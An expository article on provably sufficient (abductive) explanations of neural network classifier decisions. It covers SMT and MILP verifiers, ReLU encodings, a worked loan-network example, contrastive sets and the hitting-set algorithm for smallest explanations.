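# Provably sufficient explanations of neural network decisions, computed with SMT solvers and other verifiers

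## What it means for an explanation to be provably sufficient

A neural network that classifies inputs such as scanned digits, traffic signs or loan applications computes each decision from a list of numbers called features. A provably sufficient explanation of one decision is a set of features that guarantees it. If those features keep their values, the network makes the same decision whatever values the problem allows the other features to take. Researchers also call this an abductive explanation, or AXp. A program called a verifier proves that the explanation is sufficient by searching for an input that would break the guarantee and establishing that none exists.

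Provably sufficient explanations belong to explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for the outputs of models too complicated to read. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) sorts the field's methods by the form of their output into feature attribution, which scores every feature's importance, and feature selection, which picks out a set of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the popular tools of both kinds as largely heuristic. LIME and SHAP produce scores and Anchors produces sets, but all three rely on sampling, local approximation or assumptions about how inputs vary, and none provides a proof.

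### One decision, two kinds of answer

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the two kinds of answer can differ. Suppose a lender rates each application on three features, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h + x3 − 0.5

and approves the loan if y is above 0. An applicant with the values (1, 1, 1) gets h = 1 and y = 1.5, so the network approves.

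The middle quantity h is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most common type of neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call the first case active and the second inactive. A real network has hundreds or thousands of these neurons arranged in layers. Once we fix which neurons are active, the rest of the computation is linear arithmetic, and exact reasoning about ReLU networks depends on this fact.

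One way to explain why the network approved is to give each feature a saliency score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such scores for images by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, explains that a small change to a pixel with a large gradient would change the prediction most. At (1, 1, 1) the neuron h is active, so close to that point y equals x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5. The gradient is therefore (1, 1, 1), and the three features get equal saliency scores.

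SHAP does slightly better here. It starts from the average output over all inputs, fixes the features one at a time in every possible order, and scores each feature by its average effect on the expected output. If the three features vary independently and uniformly, the SHAP scores for y are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/2, so feature 3 ranks a little above the other two.

The other answer is a set of features whose values settle the decision. If x3 is held at 1, h cannot fall below 0 whatever x1 and x2 are, so y is at least 0.5 and the network approves. Feature 3 is therefore sufficient on its own. Features 1 and 2 are sufficient together, since x1 = x2 = 1 gives h = 1 and y = 0.5 + x3, which is at least 0.5. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because the applicant (1, 0, 0) gets y = −0.5 and is refused. The same goes for feature 2 alone.

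The gradient and the SHAP scores are calculated correctly, but the gradient measures the effect of small nudges at a single point and the SHAP scores measure averages, so neither reveals that feature 3 was enough. Marques-Silva gives a more extreme example, a small regression tree with three features whose output is 1/2 whenever the first feature equals 1. For the input (1, 1, 2), feature 1 therefore fixes the output by itself, yet the exact SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, −0.0625 for feature 2 and −0.25 for feature 3. Marques-Silva regards this as misleading to a human decision-maker, and it is hard to see how a person shown those scores would guess that feature 1 was the one that mattered. The scores do correctly divide up the gap between this output and the average output of 13/16, but few people who ask why they got a decision have that gap in mind.

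### Putting the question to a verifier

A few lines of algebra can answer this question for three features, but for a real network it is given to a verifier as a query. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) writes a query as a triple of a condition P on the input, the network N, and a condition Q on the output. The verifier must decide whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. SAT means such an input exists, and UNSAT means provably none does.

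To test whether a set of features is sufficient, P fixes those features at their original values and Q requires a different decision. The verifier then searches for a counterexample, and UNSAT means that none exists and the set is sufficient. For the set {3} in the loan network, the verifier searches for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, with x3 = 1, such that y is 0 or less. The unit h is either inactive or active. If it is inactive, then h = 0 and y = 0.5. If it is active, then h = x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0, so y is at least 0.5. Neither case allows y to be 0 or less, so the answer is UNSAT and {3} is sufficient. For {1}, the answer is SAT, with (1, 0, 0) as the counterexample. Random testing might also have found (1, 0, 0) or a similar counterexample, but it could not have proved that {3} is sufficient, because x1 and x2 can take infinitely many values.

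Many verifiers in this field are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a formula of true-or-false statements true. An SMT solver does this for formulas built from statements in some theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. One part of the solver chooses which alternatives to assume, and another checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver tries a different alternative. In a ReLU network, the alternatives are the active and inactive states of the neurons. Marabou, an open-source solver specialised for neural networks, began as a rewrite of the Reluplex procedure (Katz and colleagues, 2017). *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it splits the problem into cases and, at every step of the search, recomputes bounds on the values each neuron can reach. Tight bounds often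 show that a case is impossible before any further splitting.

Marabou's procedure for ReLU networks is complete, meaning that it always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. In the worst case, the number of combinations of neuron states to check doubles with each added ReLU. Marabou is still in current use. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists it among the state-of-the-art verifiers, alongside α-β-CROWN, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues use it in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) to compute sufficient explanations for a traffic-sign classifier.

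### The definitions

Let F be the set of all features, v the input being explained, N the network, and c = N(v) its decision, and let x range over all allowed inputs. The rest of the subject relies on four definitions.

A set S of features is a **sufficient explanation** if

for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in S) ⟹ N(x) = c.

A set of features S is sufficient to explain the decision on an input v if every allowed input that agrees with v on S gets the same decision. This condition alone is too easy to meet. As Refaeli and colleagues point out, the full feature set F is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. An explanation that lists every pixel of an image helps nobody, so researchers also require S to be minimal, in either a weaker or a stronger sense.

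A sufficient set of features S is a **subset-minimal explanation** if removing any one feature from S makes it insufficient.

S is a **smallest explanation** if it is sufficient and no sufficient set has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation may not be smallest, as in the loan network.

The last definition turns the question round. A set C of features is a **contrastive set** (CXp) if

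there is an x such that (x_i = v_i for every i outside C) and N(x) ≠ c.

In words, changing only the features in C can alter the decision. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) treats a sufficient explanation as an answer to "Why?" and a contrastive one as an answer to "Why not?", meaning why the classifier did not choose another class. If a network rejects an applicant, for example, a contrastive set contains features whose change could lead to approval.

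The same query tests both notions. A set C is contrastive exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient, so if the solver returns SAT for one set, that set is not sufficient and the remaining features form a contrastive set. The table applies the definitions to all eight subsets of the loan network's features, for the applicant (1, 1, 1).

| Features held at 1 | Lowest possible y | Verifier's answer | Result |
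|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | SAT | not sufficient |
| {1} | −0.5 | SAT | not sufficient; {2,3} is a minimal contrastive set |
| {2} | −0.5 | SAT | not sufficient; {1,3} is a minimal contrastive set |
| {3} | 0.5 | UNSAT | subset-minimal, and the smallest |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | UNSAT | subset-minimal |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | UNSAT | sufficient, but feature 1 is superfluous |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | UNSAT | sufficient, but feature 2 is superfluous |
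| {1,2,3} | 1.5 | UNSAT | sufficient, trivially |

Bassan and Katz illustrate their method on a slightly larger ReLU network with three inputs, each either 0 or 1. The same pattern appears for the input (1, 1, 1), where {1,2} is a subset-minimal explanation and {3} is the smallest.

Two subset-minimal explanations of one decision are both true of the network, and neither is the only reason for the decision. A feature can therefore be relevant to the decision even if an explanation leaves it out. Someone who saw only {3} might wrongly conclude that the network ignored features 1 and 2. Changing a single feature cannot overturn this approval, and every way of overturning it involves changing feature 3 together with feature 1 or feature 2. The explanations {3} and {1,2} each share a feature with both minimal contrastive sets. This follows from a general duality between explanations and contrastive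 sets, which later algorithms use to find smallest explanations.

The papers use these terms less consistently than this section does. Marques-Silva's surveys reserve "AXp" for subset-minimal sets and call a set that is merely sufficient a "weak AXp". Bassan and Katz use "minimal" for subset-minimal and "minimum" for smallest. They also use "PI-explanation" for the smallest kind, whereas Marques-Silva uses it for the subset-minimal kind. In a careful recent paper, Elsaleh and colleagues still introduce their task as finding "a smallest subset" of features, but then define and compute sets that are minimal only in the sense that no proper subset suffices. A reported "minimal explanation" is usually subset-minimal and not necessarily the smallest, and Refaeli and colleagues confirm that most methods for neural networks aim only for subset-minimality.

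### Why adding features never hurts

If a set of features is sufficient, so is every set that contains it, because fixing more features leaves only inputs that were already covered. Equivalently, if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is, because a counterexample that agrees with v on the whole set also agrees with v on every subset. Marques-Silva notes that this property, called monotonicity, holds for any classifier, and places it at the core of the algorithms for computing explanations.

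The first benefit of monotonicity is that it reduces the number of checks needed to test minimality. Checking every proper subset of a 50-feature explanation would take about 10^15 checks. With monotonicity, 50 are enough, because if sufficiency fails whenever a single feature is removed on its own, it also fails for every smaller subset.

Monotonicity also gives a simple algorithm for finding an explanation. It starts with all features fixed and tries to free each one in turn, which means letting it take any allowed value. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the feature stays free, and if it returns SAT, the feature is permanently fixed at its original value. The algorithm never needs to retry a feature, because the set of fixed features only shrinks, and an insufficient set cannot become sufficient by shrinking. One query per feature therefore produces a subset-minimal explanation. Searching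 through all subsets would be infeasible, since an image of 784 pixels has 2^784 of them.

The procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest explanation. In the loan network, suppose it tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Freeing feature 1 leaves {2,3}, which is sufficient, and freeing feature 2 leaves {3}, which is also sufficient. Freeing feature 3 would leave nothing fixed, so it stays, and the result is {3}. If the procedure starts with feature 3 instead, freeing it leaves {1,2}, which is sufficient. Neither feature 1 nor feature 2 can then be freed, so the result is {1,2}. The order determines which explanation the user sees, and the output does not show whether a shorter one exists.

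### What the guarantee is about

The guarantee holds only over a stated range of inputs, so changing the range can change which explanations are sufficient, even for the same network and applicant. If the lender allowed x3 to go down to −1, the set {3} would still be sufficient, but {1,2} would not, because x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = −1 gives y = −0.5. A lot of later work adjusts this range, either by limiting how far inputs may move from the original or by excluding combinations of values that could never occur.

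The claim is exact, but only for the inputs it covers. The explanation {3} amounts to the rule "if x3 = 1, approve." The proof covers every applicant with x3 = 1, including those not in the training data, but not an applicant with x3 = 0.99. The network also approves everyone with x3 above 0.5, but proving that takes a different query. Marques-Silva calls explanations of this kind "model-precise".

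A verifier can prove a set sufficient for a mistaken decision as easily as for a correct one, because the condition N(x) = c compares the network's output only with its own original decision. A sufficient explanation also does not identify causes in the world. Suppose x3 records which branch office handled the application, and the network learned to favour one branch through some accident of the training data. The explanation {3} would satisfy every definition above, and it would correctly imply that any application from that branch is approved, whatever else it contains. It would not show that the branch is a poor basis for lending, even though an applicant could get the loan by switching branches without becoming any more likely to repay it.

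## The first explanations from SMT and MILP solvers, 2018–2019

Researchers first computed provably sufficient explanations for a simpler kind of classifier than the neural network. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) computed them for classifiers that calculate the probability of a class from the features and return "yes" if it reaches a threshold. Their running example decides university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, and good enough grades. The classifier admits an applicant who has all four, and this decision has three explanations, each sufficient on its own: work experience and grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and grades. If the same applicant had failed the exam and had poor grades,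 the classifier would reject them, and those two features would be the only explanation.

Shih and colleagues called these prime-implicant explanations, after a term in logic for a condition that guarantees a formula and has no unnecessary part. They are the same as subset-minimal explanations. To find them, the program first translates the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the features in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no". It keeps the chart small by merging points from which the remaining features lead to the same decisions. An explanation can omit a feature only if the rest of the explanation forces the same decision on both branches from that feature's node, so the program can find the explanations by working down the chart from the top. On four datasets with 15 to 22 features, this took about 0.02 seconds per decision.

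Building the decision diagram takes the most computation. Shih and colleagues proved that this step is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, the simplest classifier in the family, and their best bound on the diagram's size grows like 2^(n/2) for n yes-or-no features. The method also requires each feature to have a finite number of values, so it can't handle networks with real-valued inputs.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, keeps the network as a list of constraints instead of building a chart, and runs a separate solver query for each feature. Most later work on provably sufficient explanations for neural networks builds on this method.

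### From abduction to a query

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to an illness. The formal version has a background theory F, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation E. A subset C of the hypotheses explains E if C is consistent with F, and if C and F together entail E, meaning that E is true whenever C and F are both true.

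For a neural network, F is the set of constraints that describe the network, E is the decision, and the hypotheses are the statements x_i = v_i, one for each feature. Consistency comes for free, because the original input v satisfies all of these statements at once. What remains is the entailment

C ∧ F ⊨ E

which is the definition of a sufficient explanation in logical notation. Solvers look for solutions and do not test entailment directly, but the entailment holds exactly when

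C ∧ F ∧ ¬E

has no solution. A solution would be a counterexample.

The method works for any model, not only a neural network, that can be written as constraints, provided a solver can decide whether those constraints have a solution. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) applies the same formulation to linear support vector machines, which compare one weighted sum of the features with zero. The whole query then consists of linear inequalities, so a linear programming solver can settle it in polynomial time. A ReLU network is harder because each neuron can be in one of two states.

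### Writing a ReLU as constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues took their encoding from *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017). A mixed integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually with a quantity to maximise or minimise. Without that quantity, the solver only checks whether a solution exists.

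Let t be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, including the added constant, and let h = max(0, t) be its output. The encoding splits t into a positive part h and a negative part s, and adds a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

t = h − s, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

z = 1 → h ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

If z = 1, then h is both at most 0 and at least 0, so h = 0 and t = −s ≤ 0, and the true neuron also outputs 0. If z = 0, then s = 0 by the same reasoning, so h = t ≥ 0, and the true neuron also outputs t. Every solution of the constraints therefore has h = max(0, t), and every value of t has a solution.

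The encoding fails without the variable z because, as Fischetti and Jo point out, h and s could then grow by the same amount and leave their difference unchanged. For example, the loan network refuses an applicant with the values (0, 0, 0), giving y = −0.5. Features 1 and 3 are sufficient for this refusal, because x1 = 0 keeps h at 0 whatever x2 is. If we drop z, the solver can set x2 = 1 and h = s = 1. That gives y = 0.5, an approval the network would never produce, and the solver would wrongly report that {1,3} is not sufficient.

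The two arrows are called indicator constraints, and modern MILP solvers accept them as written. Internally, a solver may replace them with the ordinary inequalities h ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ M′z, where M and M′ are upper bounds on h and s. The size of these bounds has a large effect on speed. A MILP solver typically begins by letting z be a fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but inexact. Suppose t = 0, so the true output is 0. With M = M′ = 1 and z = 0.5, the inequalities allow h to reach 0.5. With M = M′ = 100, they allow 50, and the solver has to do much more splitting to correct the error.

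Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds by going through the network layer by layer and computing the largest possible h and s for each neuron. They tested this on the problem of finding the smallest change to an image of a digit that makes a network misread it. The share of cases solved to optimality within 300 seconds rose from 24% to 98% for a network with 54 hidden neurons, and from 7% to 67% for one with 70.

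There is also an encoding without s, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on t directly, and its binary variable a is 1 when the neuron is active:

h ≥ t, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ t − l(1 − a)

Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, adapted this encoding to explanations and compared it with the indicator-constraint encoding on 12 tabular datasets. The adapted encoding has fewer variables and constraints, and they expected it to be faster throughout. It cut the time to build the constraints by up to 18%, but computing an explanation took about as long with either encoding. The 2026 tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* still presents both, with inequalities using M as the main form and the indicator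 constraints of Fischetti and Jo as the alternative.

### One query written out in full

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), whom the loan network approves, the question "is {3} sufficient?" becomes the following set of constraints.

| Constraints | Role in the query |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 | allowed inputs |
| x3 = 1 | the fixed feature, C |
| x1 + x2 − 1 = h − s | the neuron's sum, split into two parts |
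| h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z is 0 or 1 | ranges of the neuron's variables |
| z = 1 → h ≤ 0 and z = 0 → s ≤ 0 | the neuron's two states |
| y = h + x3 − 0.5 | the network's output |
| y ≤ 0 | refusal, ¬E |

Setting x3 = 1 gives y = h + 0.5. For y to be 0 or less, h would have to be −0.5 or less, but h is at least 0. The constraints are therefore UNSAT, and {3} is sufficient. The contradiction does not involve x1, x2 or z, so the solver can find it without trying the two states of the neuron separately.

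To test {1} instead, we only need to replace x3 = 1 with x1 = 1. The known counterexample (1, 0, 0) satisfies these constraints with h = s = 0. The neuron's sum is 0 here, the only case where z can be either 0 or 1. Fischetti and Jo note that this ambiguity is harmless because h is 0 either way.

Networks with more than two classes need a slightly longer negation. Such a network has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output, so the decision changes if any rival class's output reaches that of the original class. MILP solvers do not accept "or" directly, so Carvalho and colleagues give each rival class j a binary variable q_j and require at least one q_j to be 1. Setting q_j = 1 forces the output of class j to be at least as large as that of the original class, so a tie counts as a counterexample.

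When defining the allowed inputs, Carvalho and colleagues kept whole-number features as whole numbers, because they thought that making them continuous could compromise the guarantee of correctness. That seems too strong. A query over a continuous range covers all the whole numbers in it, so an UNSAT answer still holds. But the explanation may not be minimal for whole-number inputs. It might have to include the number of dependants, for example, only because the decision would change at 2.5 dependants.

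### Freeing the features one at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues used the one-pass procedure that monotonicity makes possible, with one solver call per feature. The table lists every call for the loan network in two traversal orders, with a counterexample for each SAT answer.

| Order | Feature tried | Features still fixed | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | UNSAT | free 1 |
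| | 2 | {3} | UNSAT | free 2 |
| | 3 | none | SAT, e.g. (0, 0, 0) | keep 3; explanation {3} |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | {1,2} | UNSAT | free 3 |
| | 1 | {2} | SAT, e.g. (0, 1, 0) | keep 1 |
| | 2 | {1} | SAT, e.g. (1, 0, 0) | keep 2; explanation {1,2} |

Consecutive queries are nearly identical, because the network's constraints never change and only a few of the statements x_i = v_i are added or removed. A solver that can add and remove constraints without starting over therefore has a clear advantage. Ignatiev and colleagues gave this as their reason for not trying specialised verifiers such as Reluplex, which they knew were more efficient on networks. They used general-purpose solvers instead, CPLEX for MILP and Yices2 for SMT. Yices2 had done best in a trial against three other SMT solvers.

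### Results on tables of data

The main experiment covered 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each, on subjects such as heart disease, breast cancer and types of glass. The networks were very small even for 2018, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons, though all were at least 92% accurate. For each dataset, the program had 1,800 seconds on a laptop to explain all the samples.

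The subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from fewer than 5 of the 16 features on congressional voting records to nearly 8 of the 9 on glass. For credit applications in the *australian* data, one explanation had a single feature out of 14, while another had all 14. In nine of the twelve datasets, at least one sample needed every feature, so its explanation applied only to that exact input. Ignatiev and colleagues considered 60.5% a reasonable reduction that might help people interpret a decision, but they did not test this on people. On the two datasets with the most features, explanations averaged 19 or 20 features, which is a lot for a person to take in.

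The MILP solver, CPLEX, took less than a second per explanation on average on every dataset. The SMT solver, Yices2, failed to finish one dataset in time. On the other eleven, CPLEX had the lower average on nine, although the paper describes MILP as consistently faster. Yices2 was quicker on voting records (0.04 seconds against 0.13) and marginally quicker on one of the heart datasets. The difference was larger in the hardest cases, with the slowest single explanation taking CPLEX 2.75 seconds and Yices2 more than a minute. The same experiments also computed smallest explanations, which took much longer.

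These times are a poor guide to those for deeper networks. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, ran the same algorithm and encoding, again with CPLEX, on networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. For a fixed set of samples from the *australian* data, the total time was 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four, which is only 64 hidden neurons in all.

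Queiroz and colleagues tried to reduce the solving time by cutting the ranges of up to three features in half and solving a query for each combination of halves. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, which leave some neurons with only one possible state, so those neurons no longer need binary variables. On the four-layer *australian* network, this cut the time by 37%, to 3,867 seconds. On another dataset, it eliminated no binary variables and made solving slower for the four-layer network. Savings of this size are useful but small compared with the fortyfold increase in time from adding one layer.

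### Shorter explanations of a voting record

Ignatiev and colleagues used the voting data to compare their results with those of Shih and colleagues. Each sample lists a US House member's votes on 16 issues, and the classifier predicts whether the member is a Republican or a Democrat. Shih and colleagues had trained a Bayesian classifier with 91% accuracy and explained its correct classification of one Republican. They found 30 subset-minimal explanations, the two shortest with 9 votes each. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data, and their explanations for the same voting record contained only 3 to 5 votes. They called this impressive and suggested that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian classifiers.

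This comparison, however, is between different classifiers, not between two ways of explaining one classifier. The Bayesian classifier's 9-vote explanations were provably the shortest for that classifier, so no algorithm could have found shorter ones. An explanation that fixes 9 of the 16 votes guarantees the label "Republican" for all 128 possible voting records that share those votes. One that fixes 3 guarantees it for 8,192 records, so the other 13 votes cannot change the network's label whenever those 3 come out this way. The network may have found the votes that matter, or it may be crude, and the length of the explanation does not show which. The four networks also gave four different explanations of the same record, since training starts from random values and can produce a different function each time.

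### Explaining images of digits

The hardest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues simplified the task to telling two digits apart, such as 1 and 3 or 1 and 7, and used networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. CPLEX needed about 53 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation. The individual queries were still easy, taking less than 0.07 seconds each on average, but each explanation required 784 of them. None of the SMT solvers explained any image within an hour. The explanations were long, averaging 64% of the pixels, or about 500.

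The explanations also looked odd. Those for both a 1 and a 3 consisted mainly of the bottom part of the image, because the program tried to free the pixels row by row, starting in the top left corner. In the first queries almost the whole image is fixed, so a few free pixels at the top cannot change the decision and the solver returns UNSAT. Each freed pixel stays free in all later queries and can take any shade of grey, so the room for a counterexample only grows. Eventually, changing the free pixels is almost enough to make the network classify the 1 as a 3, and freeing one more would be enough for most of the remaining pixels. The program reaches the bottom rows last, so it has to keep most of the pixels there. Feature 3 of the loan network was left out of the explanation {1,2} in the same way, because the algorithm tried it first.

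Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledged that such an explanation is logically correct but may give users no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit. They tried two other orders, one freeing the pixels farthest from the centre first and the other freeing dark pixels first. Both changed which pixels remained, but none of the explanations for the 1 followed the shape of the digit. In many images the stroke of a 1 lies inside the area that a 3 would cover, so an explanation has to include some of the dark pixels around the stroke. Otherwise, the solver could light up the missing parts of a 3. Later researchers developed better orders.

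## Minimal against smallest explanations, 2019–2023

The length of a smallest explanation depends only on the network, the input and the allowed range, while the length of a subset-minimal one also depends on the order in which the program tries to free the features. But finding a smallest explanation is much harder, so a method from 2023 instead proves a limit on how much longer an explanation can be than the smallest one.

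### What one pass proves

The one-pass procedure needs only one query per feature to find a subset-minimal explanation, because the counterexample that makes it keep a feature also proves that the feature cannot be removed from the final explanation. In the loan network with the order 3, 1, 2, the counterexample (0, 1, 0) proves that feature 1 has to stay in {1,2}, and (1, 0, 0) proves the same for feature 2.

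Neither counterexample rules out {3}, which is not a subset of {1,2}. To prove that an explanation is the smallest, we have to rule out every set with one feature fewer, including sets with features outside the explanation. By monotonicity, this also rules out all smaller sets. For an explanation with 8 of 16 features, there are 11,440 sets to rule out. For one with 500 of 784 pixels, the number has more than 200 digits.

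We can avoid this search for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Freeing a feature can lower the sum by at most a fixed amount, whatever values the other features take. The decision holds as long as these drops add up to less than the margin, which is the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first, until freeing another could change the decision, leaves the fewest features fixed.

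In the loan network, however, the effect of freeing a feature on y depends on which others are free, so no ranking of single features is sure to lead to the smallest explanation. The applicant (1, 1, 1) has a margin of 1.5, and freeing any one feature can lower y by 1. Freeing features 1 and 2 together can still lower it by only 1, because h cannot fall below 0, while freeing features 1 and 3 can lower it by 2. Additive networks, which sum one function per feature, avoid this difficulty.

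### Guess a set, then prove that no counterexample exists

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard the problem is for several kinds of classifier. They turned it into a yes-or-no question: for a given network, input and number k, does a sufficient explanation with at most k features exist? Written out, the question is whether

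there is a set S with |S| ≤ k such that, for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in S) ⟹ N(x) = c.

This statement is hard to decide because it has a "there is" followed by a "for all". A question with only a "there is" belongs to the class NP, where a correct guess is quick to check. "Is this set insufficient?" is an example, because running the network once is enough to confirm a guessed counterexample. "Is this set sufficient?" has only a "for all" and belongs to the complementary class, coNP. The smallest-explanation question has both parts, so even after guessing the right set, someone still has to prove that no counterexample to it exists.

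Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues define it as the problems that NP would contain if an oracle answered NP questions instantly. They proved that the question above is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, when the classifier is a ReLU network with yes-or-no features. The table gives their results for three kinds of classifier. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer, and the decision diagrams here never check the same feature twice on one path.

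| Task | Perceptron | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a given set is sufficient | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change alters the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient explanation | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a ReLU network, a smallest contrastive set is easier to find than a smallest sufficient explanation. We only have to guess one altered input and run the network on it, rather than check every input that matches the explanation's fixed features.

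Most researchers believe, though no one has proved, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are strictly harder than those in NP. If so, no general method can find a smallest explanation with only polynomially many verifier calls, whereas finding a subset-minimal one takes a single call per feature. These are worst-case results, and an individual network may be much easier to explain.

### Every explanation has to hit every contrastive set

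The practical methods for finding smallest explanations rely on the duality between sufficient explanations and contrastive sets. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set for the contrastive sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them.

Suppose S contains no feature from some contrastive set C. By definition, changing only the features in C can alter the decision. The altered input still agrees with the original on S, so S is not sufficient. Now suppose S is not sufficient. The verifier can then find an input that agrees with the original on S but gets a different decision. The features that differ between the two inputs form a contrastive set, and S contains none of them.

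The subset-minimal explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and a smallest explanation is a hitting set with the fewest members. Conversely, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. Marques-Silva traces the result to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems, which relates sets of components that cannot all be working to the sets of faults that would account for the failure.

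In the loan network, the minimal contrastive sets are {1,3} and {2,3}. Feature 3 belongs to both, so {3} is a hitting set. A hitting set without feature 3 must contain feature 1 to hit the first set and feature 2 to hit the second, which gives {1,2}. These are the only minimal hitting sets, so they are all the subset-minimal explanations, as the table of all eight subsets also showed. Conversely, a set that hits both explanations, {3} and {1,2}, must contain feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal ones are the contrastive sets {1,3} and {2,3}.

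Marques-Silva derives as a corollary that a feature appears in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set. To check whether a network's decision depends on a feature at all, one can therefore look for either kind of set containing it.

### The hitting-set algorithm

A program could list all the contrastive sets and then compute a smallest hitting set, but there may be exponentially many contrastive sets. It could also pass the whole "there is, for all" statement to a solver that handles both quantifiers. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, tried a method built on such a solver for abduction problems in propositional logic, and it solved none of their benchmarks. An approach that divided the work between two simpler solvers did much better. It builds on earlier algorithms that collect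 the sets to hit only as needed, which is why the hitting sets are called "implicit".

Ignatiev and colleagues adapted this approach to neural networks in 2019. The program keeps a list of the contrastive sets found so far, which starts empty. In each round, one solver computes a smallest hitting set h for the list, and the verifier checks whether h is sufficient. If the verifier returns UNSAT, h is a smallest explanation and the program stops. If it returns SAT, the program adds the features that the counterexample changed to the list as a new contrastive set and starts another round.

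Here is one possible run on the loan network. When several hitting sets have the same size, the program may pick any of them.

| Round | Contrastive sets known | h | Verifier's answer | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty set | SAT, (0, 0, 0) | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,2,3} | {1} | SAT, (1, 0, 0) | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {2,3} | {2} | SAT, (0, 1, 0) | {1,3} |
| 4 | {1,2,3}, {2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | UNSAT | none; {3} is a smallest explanation |

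The result is a smallest explanation because every sufficient set must hit all the contrastive sets, and no set smaller than h hits all of those on the list. The same argument holds in every round, so the size of h is always a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation.

The speed of the search depends heavily on which counterexamples the verifier returns. In the first round, it could have returned (1, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0). The program would then have added {2,3} to the list and might have reached {3} in the second round. A counterexample that changes every free feature is the least useful, since it rules out only h and its subsets. If the verifier keeps returning such counterexamples, the program works through the sets almost one by one. The program can shrink each contrastive set before adding it to the list, but that takes more queries.

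Computing the hitting sets is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can handle it in practice. Every h before the last one is insufficient, so a run that stops early yields a lower bound but no explanation. The one-pass procedure always has a sufficient set, so stopping it early still yields an explanation, though it may not be minimal.

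### What the smallest explanations saved in 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues ran both algorithms on their 12 datasets, with the same limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset. The table gives per-sample averages for some of the datasets, with CPLEX answering the queries.

| Dataset (features) | Features, subset-minimal | Features, smallest | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
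| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
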